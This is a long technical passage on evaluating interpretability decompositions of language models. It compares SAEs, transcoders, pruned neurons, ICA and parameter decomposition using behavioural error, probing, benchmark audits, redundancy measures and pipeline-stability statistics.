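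A second model from the same work, a dense MLP trained to imitate the sparse one, allows a fairer test. Each of its neurons mixes about 150 of the original neurons. Evaluators could fit SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition to this dense copy and check which best recovers the original vectors. The neurons would no longer score best automatically, and the transcoder would no longer have the same form as its target. The copy might still compute its outputs differently from the original, so a method could describe the copy correctly and miss some of the original vectors.

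### Reporting the gain over a control

Once each method has its own control, an evaluator can report two kinds of gain:

$$G = S - S_{\text{control}}, \qquad G_{\text{rel}} = \frac{S - S_{\text{control}}}{1 - S_{\text{control}}}$$

Suppose method A scores 0.85 and its frozen-encoder control 0.75, while method B scores 0.78 and its control 0.55. The gains over the controls are 0.10 for A and 0.23 for B. The relative gains, which account for A having less room to improve, are 0.40 and 0.51. Training added more to B's score, but A's components are still easier to understand by this measure, so A is the better choice for someone who wants a method to use. The gains are more relevant to someone studying what training contributes.

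The gain depends heavily on which control the evaluator picks. For example, Korznikov and colleagues found that a fully trained JumpReLU SAE on Llama 3 8B scored 0.798 on probing with one latent.

| Control | Control's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.768 | 0.030 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn uniformly | 0.685 | 0.113 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to match the activations' covariance | 0.500 | 0.298 |

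The last control explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, so its training had evidently failed. The gain of 0.298 therefore reflects the control's failure more than the SAE's quality. Controls need the same checks for convergence and dead components as the methods. Every method in a comparison also needs a control that randomises the same thing.

Gains over a random network can mislead even when the fitting works, because the network changes along with the decomposition. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the random model scored higher on one measure of how well latents separate concepts. That measure is the drop in a classifier's accuracy when the evaluator removes certain latents, and the random model's classifiers started from much lower accuracy. The random model also had a lower KL divergence, but its predictions were essentially random to begin with. Subtracting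 either figure from the trained model's would make training look harmful.

A gain of zero can also hide a real change. If a random network's latents respond to single words and a trained network's latents respond to ideas, both may score 0.80. Reporting the gain separately for low and high token entropy would show the difference, if the random network has enough high-entropy latents to score.

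## Testing behaviour, coverage and redundancy

Interpretability scores rate components one at a time, so a decomposition can score well and still explain little of the model. Its readable components may account for only a small share of the computation, with the rest done by components that nobody can describe. Many of the readable components may respond to the same thing, or they may activate in a clear pattern but have no effect on later layers. A judge who reads passages can't detect any of these problems, so evaluators have to measure them separately.

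### Inserting a decomposition into the model

Evaluators can compare all the methods by using the KL divergence to measure how much each one changes the model's next-token probabilities. What they insert into the model depends on the method.

| Method | What the evaluator inserts |
|---|---|
| Neurons | The MLP with all but its *k* strongest neurons set to zero |
| PCA, ICA, semi-NMF, SAE | The reconstruction, in place of the activation vector at the site |
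| Per-layer transcoder | The transcoder's output, in place of the MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The summed contributions of the latents from that layer and all earlier ones, in place of every MLP's output |
| Parameter decomposition | Weight matrices that contain only the subcomponents active on that token |

Reconstructing activations from ICA takes the most steps. The evaluator sets the weak scores to zero, applies the inverse of the fitted map, adds the mean back and restores each vector's original length. If all 768 components of a GPT-2 Small layer are kept, these steps reproduce the activations exactly, so the behavioural error is zero even if the directions are meaningless. The error is therefore informative only after a cut-off has made the scores sparse. For a similar reason, the evaluator must leave out whatever a method fails to reconstruct. Researchers sometimes add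 an SAE's reconstruction error back to study one latent in an otherwise unchanged model, but this makes the behavioural error zero for any SAE.

Behavioural errors from different sites need a common reference point. Karvonen and colleagues use the loss recovered,

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's cross-entropy loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and two decompositions each raise it to 3.2. One replaces the residual stream, where zeros would raise the loss to 8.0, so it recovers 96 per cent. The other replaces a single MLP's output, where zeros would raise the loss to only 3.3, so it recovers 33 per cent. The percentages measure how much of each site's contribution survives, while the added loss measures the damage to the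 model, which is the same in both cases.

Zeros are also an easy baseline to beat. If replacing the MLP's output with its average gives a loss of 3.25, a method that always outputs this average recovers 17 per cent. Using the average output as the baseline instead reduces that score to zero.

### Pruned neurons against transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons had higher reconstruction error and behavioural error than transcoders at a given sparsity. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the strongest neurons and changed nothing else. The KL divergence was high, and the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. They suspect a normalisation step after each of Gemma 3's MLPs is responsible.

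They then added a linear correction to the pruned output *y*:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

The matrix starts as the identity, so at first the correction does nothing. Training minimises both each layer's reconstruction error and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. With the correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a higher reconstruction error. The same was true of the other models Shabalin and Piotrowski tested.

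The two errors can rank methods differently because reconstruction error counts the variance missed in every direction, whether or not later layers use that direction. Suppose an MLP's output has two independent coordinates with variances of 1 and 9, and later layers read only the smaller one. Method A reproduces the larger coordinate exactly and half the variance of the smaller, so it leaves only 5 per cent of the total variance unexplained but does not preserve the model's predictions. Method B reproduces only the smaller coordinate, which preserves the predictions even though 90 per cent of the variance is unexplained.

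Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore argue that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. They also tried richer corrections, which added a linear path from the layer's input and then an extra learned vector for each neuron. These lowered the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. With the linear path, the neurons' reconstruction error also fell below the transcoders', but part of the output then bypasses the neurons, as it bypasses the latents in a skip transcoder.

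### Whether the correction is fair

There is a good case for allowing some correction. Gradient descent fits a transcoder's decoder to work with a few active latents, while a neuron's output vector was fitted to work alongside thousands of others. Dropping the weak neurons removes their average contribution, which the constant *b* can put back. The plain correction is also modest. It can be folded into the neurons' output vectors, since

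$$W_{\text{recon}}(W_{\text{down}}\,a) = (W_{\text{recon}}W_{\text{down}})\,a$$

where *a* holds the neurons' activity values and $W_{\text{down}}$ their output vectors. It therefore adds no components and leaves the neurons' input weights alone. On Gemma 3 4B it has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with 79 million in the MLP itself.

The objection is that the correction is trained on the same measure used to compare the methods. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not describe a matching fine-tune for the transcoders, which are usually trained for reconstruction. This difference can matter a lot. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders end-to-end, the change of objective was enough to remove parameter decomposition's lead. The correction was also trained on FineWeb, the web text used for the test, which could give it a further small advantage.

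An evaluator could settle this by attaching the same linear map to each transcoder's output and training it on the same text with the same two losses. Shabalin and Piotrowski took their weighting of the losses from earlier work on briefly fine-tuning SAEs, so the step should be easy to apply to transcoders. If the transcoders then had the lower KL divergence, the neurons' lead would have come from the training objective. The evaluator could also train the neurons' correction on reconstruction error alone. The current result shows that a small set of active neurons can preserve the model's predictions well once their output weights have been adjusted, but not that neurons would beat transcoders trained for the same purpose.

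### Responses to small changes

A replacement can give the right output on ordinary text and still react wrongly when someone edits its input. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a transcoder, the Jacobian at one token is

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^\top$$

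where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent *i*. On Gemma 3 4B at layer 22, its cosine similarity to the MLP's own Jacobian was about 0.3. The latents that closely match a single neuron reached the same figure by themselves, and the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, pruned neurons without any correction scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoders.

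Neurons have a built-in advantage here, because their Jacobian consists of terms taken directly from the MLP's. The low score of the other latents is more informative. It suggests that they help reproduce the MLP's outputs without matching how it computes them, so a user should be cautious about using them to predict the effect of an edit. The test covers only very small changes, and larger edits could behave differently.

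An attribution graph shows how components influence one prediction. Its Replacement Score is the share of influence that passes through components instead of error terms. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active components per token, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders did not.

### Probing for concepts and for word pairs

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons and transcoders on sparse probing, in which a classifier has to detect a labelled concept from a few components. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks assembled by Kantamneni and colleagues, on subjects such as sentiment, programming code and toxicity. Neurons, split by sign, scored higher on average for every reported model and number of components. With one component on Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, the transcoder scored higher on 18, and the two tied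 on 25.

The tasks the transcoders won were consistently about bigrams, pairs of adjacent words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built 1,500 more tasks of this kind from the first six layers. In each task, half the examples contain the pair and half contain only one of its words in the relevant position. The scores in the table are areas under the ROC curve, except in the last row.

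| Measure | Gemma 3 4B neurons | Gemma 3 4B transcoder | Qwen 3 4B neurons | Qwen 3 4B transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 tasks, one component | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.864 | 0.819 |
| 113 tasks, 16 components | 0.919 | 0.907 | 0.909 | 0.890 |
| Bigrams at layer 0, one component | 0.891 | 0.988 | 0.946 | 0.992 |
| Bigrams at layer 0, eight components | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Strongest firing contains the bigram | 0.0% | 75.6% | 0.6% | 21.7% |

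For the last row, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the component that the best one-component probe had selected for each bigram and checked whether the passage on which it fired most strongly contained that bigram. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder latent's passage contained the bigram in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the neuron's passage almost never did.

A neuron can do well on the probe and fail this check because the probe's examples all contain at least one word of the pair. Suppose a bigram occurs ten times in a million tokens, and a neuron fires (exceeds some threshold) on 95 per cent of those occurrences and 1 per cent of all other tokens. A classifier could use it to separate the pair from near misses. But in ordinary text it would fire about 10,000 times per million tokens, and fewer than one in 1,000 of those firings would be on the bigram. Someone reading the passages where it fires would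 be unlikely to guess that it helps to identify "social security".

The neurons do contain the information, since eight of them together identify bigrams almost perfectly, but it is spread across several neurons that each respond to other things too. Not every transcoder has a latent for each bigram. The Qwen transcoder in the bigram rows used a Matryoshka objective, and a plain TopK transcoder with similar probe scores matched the bigram in only 2.6 per cent of cases.

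The check also covers only early layers, where few transcoder latents resemble neurons. The gap might be smaller in later layers, where many do. It was smaller in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many small MLPs, only some of which it uses on each token. Its neurons matched the bigram in 20.1 per cent of cases.

It is also unclear whether the 113-task result used pruned or dense neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call them pruned in their main text and dense in a note to the results. If they were dense, the classifier could use weak activity values that the pruned model discards, so the neurons that did best on probing would be a slightly different decomposition from the neurons that did best on KL divergence.

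### ICA on two SAEBench tests

Liu and Han ran ICA through two SAEBench tests on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, treating the positive and negative sides of each component as separate features. For sparse probing, they used SAEBench's eight default datasets. One task is to pick out articles about world affairs from a news collection.

ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, another method that avoids most of the training an SAE needs. On Gemma 2 2B, Liu and Han cut a Matryoshka SAE down to its first few latents to test whether small dictionaries generally do well. The cut-down versions scored below ICA, so ICA's small size alone doesn't explain its result.

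The other test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether an evaluator can remove one concept without disturbing related ones. The evaluator trains a classifier for each class of article, zeroes the *N* features most associated with one class, reconstructs the activations, and runs all the classifiers again. If accuracy falls by 0.20 for the target class and by 0.05 on average for the others, the score is the difference, 0.15. To apply this test to ICA, Liu and Han subtracted each component's negative side from its positive side and mapped the edited scores back through the fitted inverse.

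ICA beat the public SAEs when *N* was small or moderate, but the SAEs matched or beat it when *N* was large. Liu and Han point out that the same *N* is a larger share of a smaller basis. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so ICA gives at most 4,608 sides, two per component, and removing 500 of them takes out at least about 11 per cent. Removing 500 latents from an SAE with 16,384 takes out about 3 per cent.

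Matching *N* also doesn't match the size of the edit. An ICA side is nonzero on about half of all tokens, while a typical SAE latent is nonzero on very few. Removing ten ICA sides may therefore change the activations much more than removing ten latents, which could help ICA at small *N* and hurt it at large *N*. Plotting the score against the average squared change in the activations would distinguish this effect from how cleanly the components separate the concepts.

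### An audit of the benchmark

The value of these results depends on whether the tests can identify a better decomposition. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six SAEBench measures, including targeted probe perturbation and a related test, spurious correlation removal. This related test starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as texts in which every doctor is male. The evaluator removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

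Chanin, who is also one of SAEBench's authors, used three tests:

- scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds, which should give nearly the same result
- scoring SAEs at many points during training, where scores should generally rise
- scoring SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench's artificial data, where scores should rise with the recovery of the known features.

| Measure | Mean and standard deviation over five seeds | Rank correlation with recovery of true directions |
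|---|---|---|
| Default probing, one latent | 0.722 ± 0.009 | 0.70 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 ± 0.001 | Not tested separately |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 ± 0.010 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 ± 0.010 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 ± 0.008 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 ± 0.022 | −0.64 |

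The correlations in the table are for concepts that the artificial SAEs had room to represent. As a control, Chanin also ran targeted probe perturbation on concepts too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn. The scores for these concepts should not have correlated with SAE quality, but the correlation was 0.42 with 10 latents and 0.71 with 500, higher than for the concepts the SAEs could learn. The positive correlation of 0.60 is therefore weak support for the measure.

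Both intervention scores also fell during training when the evaluator removed 500 latents. With 10 latents, spurious correlation removal fell for two of the four SAEs. This evidence isn't decisive, because an SAE could get worse at separating concepts as it gets better at reconstruction. The artificial data provide stronger evidence. Chanin built a perfect decomposition from the true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal with 10 latents. He advises against using either measure.

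Probing did better. The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable non-reconstruction measure and consistently separated four very different SAEs throughout training, but it did poorly on variants of one architecture. On the artificial data, probing with 16 latents exceeded 0.99 accuracy for almost every SAE, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

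But reliable probing can't replace an intervention test. Chanin scrambled the decoder vectors of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but wrote the wrong direction. Probing on the 113 datasets stayed at 0.881 and the description score at 0.790. Targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents fell from 0.046 to 0.004, so it responds to this kind of damage even though it ranks working SAEs poorly. The disentanglement score from the editing test that swaps facts about cities fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and it also varied very little between seeds. That makes the editing test the more promising intervention test, but SAEBench's datasets for it were built for Gemma 2 2B.

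### What remains of the ICA result

The probing result is the stronger of the two. ICA's scores come from the default datasets, where Chanin would trust a difference between two single runs with one latent only if it were at least about 0.035. Liu and Han average over two layers, which makes their scores somewhat more precise, and ICA's consistent lead over PCA on three models is unlikely to be chance. Its near ties with SAEs are weaker evidence. Running ICA on the 113 datasets would test the claim with little work, and it would be worth including neurons too, since they beat transcoders there in Shabalin and Piotrowski's results.

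ICA's lead on targeted probe perturbation is much weaker evidence. ICA was ahead at small and moderate *N*, but the audit found that at small *N* the score was noisiest and unrelated to the recovery of true features. Liu and Han cite the audit and call the test a diagnostic that must be used with other evidence. The audit tested only SAEs, so it doesn't refute their result. ICA edits may have affected the target classifier more than the others, but this isn't good evidence that ICA separates concepts better than SAEs do.

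Liu and Han also report a human check, in which a second expert wrote new prompts to test 127 labels that the first annotators had marked as high-confidence. The expert judged 121 supported and six partly supported, which shows that a selected group of ICA components is readable. Neither this check nor the two benchmarks measures how well a sparse set of ICA components preserves the model's predictions, so ICA's behavioural error still needs testing.

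### Measuring redundancy

Cao and colleagues score diversity alongside interpretability, because every component of a decomposition could be readable and mean the same thing. For each component *c*, they collect up to 400 passages on which it fires and list the token types, meaning distinct vocabulary entries, on which it fires at least twice. Calling this set $T_c$, the similarity of two components is their Jaccard overlap:

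$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{|T_{c_1} \cap T_{c_2}|}{|T_{c_1} \cup T_{c_2}|}$$

If two components each fire on 18 token types and share 11 of them, the union contains 25 and the similarity is 0.44. The reported figure is the average over all pairs in a sample of 500 components, and lower is better. The sample includes only components with firing densities between 0.005 and 0.1 per cent, because frequent components would overlap on common words.

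Each cell below gives the intruder score, where chance is 0.20, followed by the average similarity.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68, 0.01 | 0.62, 0.03 | 0.57, 0.03 |
| Transcoder for one weight matrix | 0.54, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.05 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 0.37, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.44 | 0.22, 0.18 |
| The same with local reconstruction added | 0.43, 0.00 | 0.25, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.24 |

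An average similarity of 0.44 means that typical pairs of components fired on many of the same tokens, which fits the chance-level intruder score. Cao and colleagues also rescored the older method with firing thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1. Its intruder scores stayed near chance on the two larger models, so weak firings don't explain the gap on those models. They say that adding local reconstruction improved diversity on all three models, but on Qwen 3 8B the similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.24, which means diversity fell.

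The measure detects when nearly all of a decomposition's components overlap, but it is poor at detecting small groups of duplicates. Suppose the 500 sampled components form 100 groups of five identical ones, with no overlap between groups. Each component matches four of the other 499, so the average similarity is 0.008, or 0.01 in the table, even though only 100 of the components are distinct. Reporting each component's similarity to its closest counterpart would reveal the duplicates, since every value would be 1. The search for that counterpart has to cover the whole dictionary, because a sample of 500 from 24,576 components would usually leave out a component's duplicates.

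Token types also leave out context. A component for financial banks and one for river banks both fire on "bank" and would look redundant, while two latents for different endings of Polish surnames would look unrelated. Comparing the exact positions at which components fire fixes the first problem. For the second, an evaluator could merge the two latents into one and check whether the KL divergence changes. The merged latent would have a single output vector, and its activity value would be the sum of the strengths of the two latents' contributions. If the KL divergence doesn't change, one component would have been enough.

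### Testing what a component writes

Components that fire in a clear pattern still need to be tested for their effect. Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of each weight matrix and estimated which SAE latent each component affected most. A judge then rated how similar the component and that latent were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 3. The score is the gain in this rating over random pairings. On Gemma 2 2B, Cao and colleagues' method scored 0.30, while Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored −0.02.

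They also deleted components from the weights to change one chosen SAE latent, and compared the change in that latent with the change in the others. On Qwen 3 8B, the ratio of target change to other change was 6.7 times that of random deletions when they used their own method, and 0.9 times when they used Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The edits were less precise in absolute terms, since the recorded change in the other latents was still about 19 times the change in the target.

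Neither test measures effects beyond the matrix's output, which may favour methods trained to reconstruct that output. Bushnaq and colleagues' method is designed to preserve the model's final predictions, and a component can matter for those without matching any single SAE latent. Deleting components and measuring the model's answers avoids this problem. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of transcoder latents that match known arithmetic neurons at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. This effect would be easy to miss in an average over general text, where sums are rare.

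### Reporting the results together

Readability and behavioural error become more useful when an evaluator combines them in one experiment. The evaluator inserts only the components that pass a readability threshold, holds the others at their average values, and measures the KL divergence again. The readable components' coverage is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{readable}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{mean}}}$$

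where $\text{KL}_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence when the site's average output replaces the whole computation. This needs a score for every component that fires in the test text, so a cheap score such as example embedding may be the only practical choice for a large dictionary.

Suppose two methods decompose the same MLP with the same number of active components, and replacing the MLP's output with its average gives a KL divergence of 0.50.

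| Measurement | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average intruder score | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Share of components with enough firings to score | 60% | 95% |
| KL divergence with all active components | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence with readable components only | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Coverage by readable components | 40% | 70% |
| Median similarity to the closest other component | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A's components are easier to recognise, but B's readable components account for more of the model's behaviour and repeat one another less. A weighted total of the intruder score and coverage would put A ahead if the intruder score had more than two-thirds of the weight, and B ahead otherwise, but the measurements don't determine what that weight should be. Karvonen and colleagues met the same problem with real SAEs, where a single total would have hidden either a weakness or a strength. Matryoshka SAEs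 did slightly worse than other designs on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but did best on five of SAEBench's eight measures at typical sparsity levels.

An evaluator can still rank methods when one is at least as good as the others on every row. Otherwise the choice depends on the use, and it helps to state the minimum requirements in advance. Someone who wants to explain individual predictions might accept only methods with a KL divergence below 0.10 and choose B, which has the highest coverage of those. Someone looking for a few clear examples to study might prefer A despite its gaps.

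An average intruder score also may not show whether the readable components are the ones that most affect the model's output. To check, an evaluator can remove sampled components one at a time, record the KL divergence from the original output on the tokens where each one fires, and plot it against the component's intruder score. If the components with the largest effects score 0.40 and those with the smallest effects score 0.90, a high average mostly reflects components whose removal changes the output very little.

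## Deciding whether a difference comes from the method

Suppose an evaluator finds that method A scores 0.05 higher than method B. The difference may come from the methods, the pipeline, the particular training runs, or the components that happened to be sampled. Writing the score as a sum of these effects helps to separate them.

### The parts of a score

The score of one component is

$$s = \mu + M_m + P_p + (MP)_{mp} + R_r + C_c + \varepsilon$$

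Here μ is the overall average. $M_m$ is how far method *m* lies above or below that average across pipelines, and $P_p$ is how much pipeline *p* raises or lowers all methods equally. The interaction $(MP)_{mp}$ is how much method *m* gains or loses under pipeline *p* beyond those two effects. $R_r$ is the effect of the training seed, the random number that sets a run's starting weights and the order of its data. $C_c$ is how far component *c* lies from the average of its run, and ε is noise, the variation between repeated scores of the same component by the evaluator in the same pipeline.

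If both methods go through pipeline 1, the difference between their averages is

$$\bar s_{A1} - \bar s_{B1} = (M_A - M_B) + \left[(MP)_{A1} - (MP)_{B1}\right] + \text{differences in seeds, components and noise}$$

The pipeline term $P_1$ cancels, which is the reason for using a shared pipeline, but the interaction remains. The table gives an example without noise.

| | Pipeline 1 | Pipeline 2 | Average |
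|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.750 |
| Method B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.735 |
| A minus B | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.015 |

Averaged over both pipelines, A leads by 0.015. The interaction adds 0.035 to that lead under pipeline 1 and subtracts 0.035 under pipeline 2. A study that used only pipeline 1 would report a lead of 0.05, 70 per cent of which would come from the interaction. Comparing scores from separate papers is even riskier if they used different pipelines, because the pipeline term no longer cancels. If A's score came from pipeline 1 and B's from pipeline 2, A would seem to lead by 0.08. If the pipelines were swapped, B would seem to lead by 0.05.

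The cut-off for causal importance is probably a real example of such an interaction. Counting every value above zero as a firing applies the same rule to every method, but it may lower the intruder scores of Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents more than those of transcoder latents. The evaluator has to try a second rule to detect this, because sampling more components under the first won't reveal it.

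### How much the pipeline matters

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far pipeline choices move the scores of SAE latents. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B (a multilingual model from Switzerland), and four metrics: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Each experiment changed one thing:

- the corpus, which was the Pile (a mixed collection that was also the SAEs' training text), cleaned web pages, Wikipedia or computer code
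- the draw, a random choice of ten passages from the 100 on which a latent fires most strongly, repeated five times
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description alongside the original
- the type of SAE, which was standard, BatchTopK or Matryoshka.

Gemini Flash was the judge in every experiment, and none covered more than 267 latents. Van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each source. Each cell gives the percentage for Pythia, then for Apertus.

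| Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Type of SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38, 39 | 50, 47 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Detection | 60, 46 | 20, 17 | 11, 9 | 8, 13 | 1, 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48, 29 | 11, 8 | 11, 6 | 29, 57 | 0, 0 |
| Purity | 24, 23 | 63, 62 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 |

The four pipeline choices together outweigh the type of SAE for every metric on both models. The gap is smallest for detection on Apertus, at 85 per cent against 15, though the paper gives the lower figure as 11 elsewhere. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in pipelines rather than in SAEs. Their evidence is strong, since changing the corpus or the draw could change some scores a lot.

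The shares are less informative about two SAEs scored in the same pipeline. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 over the four corpora and from 0.60 to 0.76 over the three SAEs. The standard deviation of these averages is about 0.06 for the corpora and 0.08 for the SAEs, so the type of SAE moved the average slightly more than the corpus did. Yet the corpus has a share of 38 per cent and the type of SAE a share of 2 per cent. This is probably because the corpus share includes rises and falls in individual latents' scores, which largely cancel in the average. A latent in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so the share for the type of SAE can include only changes in averages.

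The statistical model also has no interaction term, and van der Ben and colleagues compared the three SAEs under a single pipeline, so we can't tell from their study whether a different corpus would have changed which SAE scored highest. The shares also depend on the options they tried. Moving from web pages to computer code is a large change, but three SAEs trained on the same site are fairly similar, so adding neurons or ICA to the comparison might have raised the method's share considerably.

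### The reliability of single components

To measure how well a component's score survives a change in the pipeline, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance of the components' true scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one component's score across conditions. If the components' scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each score moves by about 0.05 between conditions, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.80. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. An estimate can fall slightly below zero, which means that two scores of the same component are no more alike than scores of two different components. Pythia is again listed first in each cell.

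| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description usually has little effect on the score, except under fuzzing, but drawing new passages changes almost all the results. For one latent in Pythia, the explainer wrote nearly the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Scores therefore need to be compared across draws even when the descriptions agree.

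Low agreement between scores from different corpora is harder to interpret, because a latent that responds to legal citations should score differently on court records and on computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores were also unstable between the Pile and cleaned web pages, which are both general text.

Some of the instability may come from short tests. The simulation prompt calls for one prediction per passage, although the paper defines the metric token by token. If each score is based on about ten predictions, a correlation near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.3, which is roughly the spread the study found among latents. In that case, using more passages would make the scores much more stable. The fuzzing results may not carry over to other pipelines. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where chance is 0.5, whereas Paulo and colleagues' judge was 75 to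 85 per cent accurate on Pythia-160M. When every score is close to chance, a second run has little real variation to reproduce.

A second measure shows whether the same components come out on top. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the *k* highest-scoring components under two conditions, their overlap is

$$J_k = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}, \qquad J_k^{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

where *N* is the number of components scored. Dividing the observed overlap by the chance value gives the lift. With 267 latents and *k* = 10, chance is 0.019. Two lists that share nine of their ten latents have an overlap of 9/11 and a lift of about 43, which is the figure for detection on Pythia after rewording. After a new draw, the lift was 2.1 for detection and 0.8 for simulation, so the second list was close to a fresh random choice. Ties may account for part of the detection result. The detection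 scores that the paper prints for single latents come in steps of 0.05, and when many latents share the top score, the rule for breaking ties decides which ten make the list.

### The stability check and the reporting list

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before interpreting a difference between SAEs. The evaluator picks one pipeline choice, varies only that choice across several runs, and computes the ICC and the lift. An ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 is a warning. They recommend varying the draw by default, since it is the easiest thing to repeat and often the least stable. In their own tests, all four metrics had an ICC below 0.5 on both models.

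Averaging several draws makes a component's score more reliable. If one draw has an ICC of $\rho$, the average of *K* draws has

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

Using five draws raises the ICC for detection on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.52, and using fourteen raises it to 0.75. The extra draws are probably worthwhile for someone who wants to pick out the ten clearest components.

Their reporting list has five entries:

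- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of firing passages per component and the rule for selecting them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the lift.

For a comparison of decomposition methods, the list also needs to include the judge, the firing threshold, and the number of training seeds per method. The judge may be missing because the study never varied it.

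### Unstable components and stable averages

Van der Ben and colleagues advise against comparing SAEs across papers with a metric that fails their check, unless the pipelines have been standardised. This advice does not apply to every comparison of averages, because a metric can be useless for ranking components and still measure an average precisely.

One reason is that the ICC depends on how much the components differ. If the movement between conditions stays at 0.05 but the standard deviation of the true scores drops from 0.10 to 0.03, the ICC falls from 0.80 to 0.26, even though the measurement is just as precise. The other reason is that independent errors partly cancel when averaged. If the noise in each component's score has a standard deviation of 0.20, the noise in the average over 250 components has a standard deviation of only 0.013.

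The study's own detection scores show this pattern. On Apertus, the ICC across draws was 0.07, yet the five averages all lay between 0.599 and 0.604. Chanin found the same stability on a larger scale when he computed SAEBench's description score five times for each of four public SAEs, with 1,000 newly chosen latents each time. For each SAE, the standard deviation of the five averages was at most 0.004.

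Van der Ben and colleagues write that mean scores are stable under most conditions, but the average simulation score is an exception.

| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, average simulation score | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus, average simulation score | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
| Difference | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.063 | −0.004 | 0.004 |

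These averages vary by about 0.6 between draws on each model, and the draws rank in the same order on both, although the models are unrelated. If each latent's passages were chosen independently at random, averages over some 200 latents would differ by only a few hundredths. The passages in each draw must therefore have something in common across latents, perhaps because each draw picked the same ranks from every latent's 100 strongest passages.

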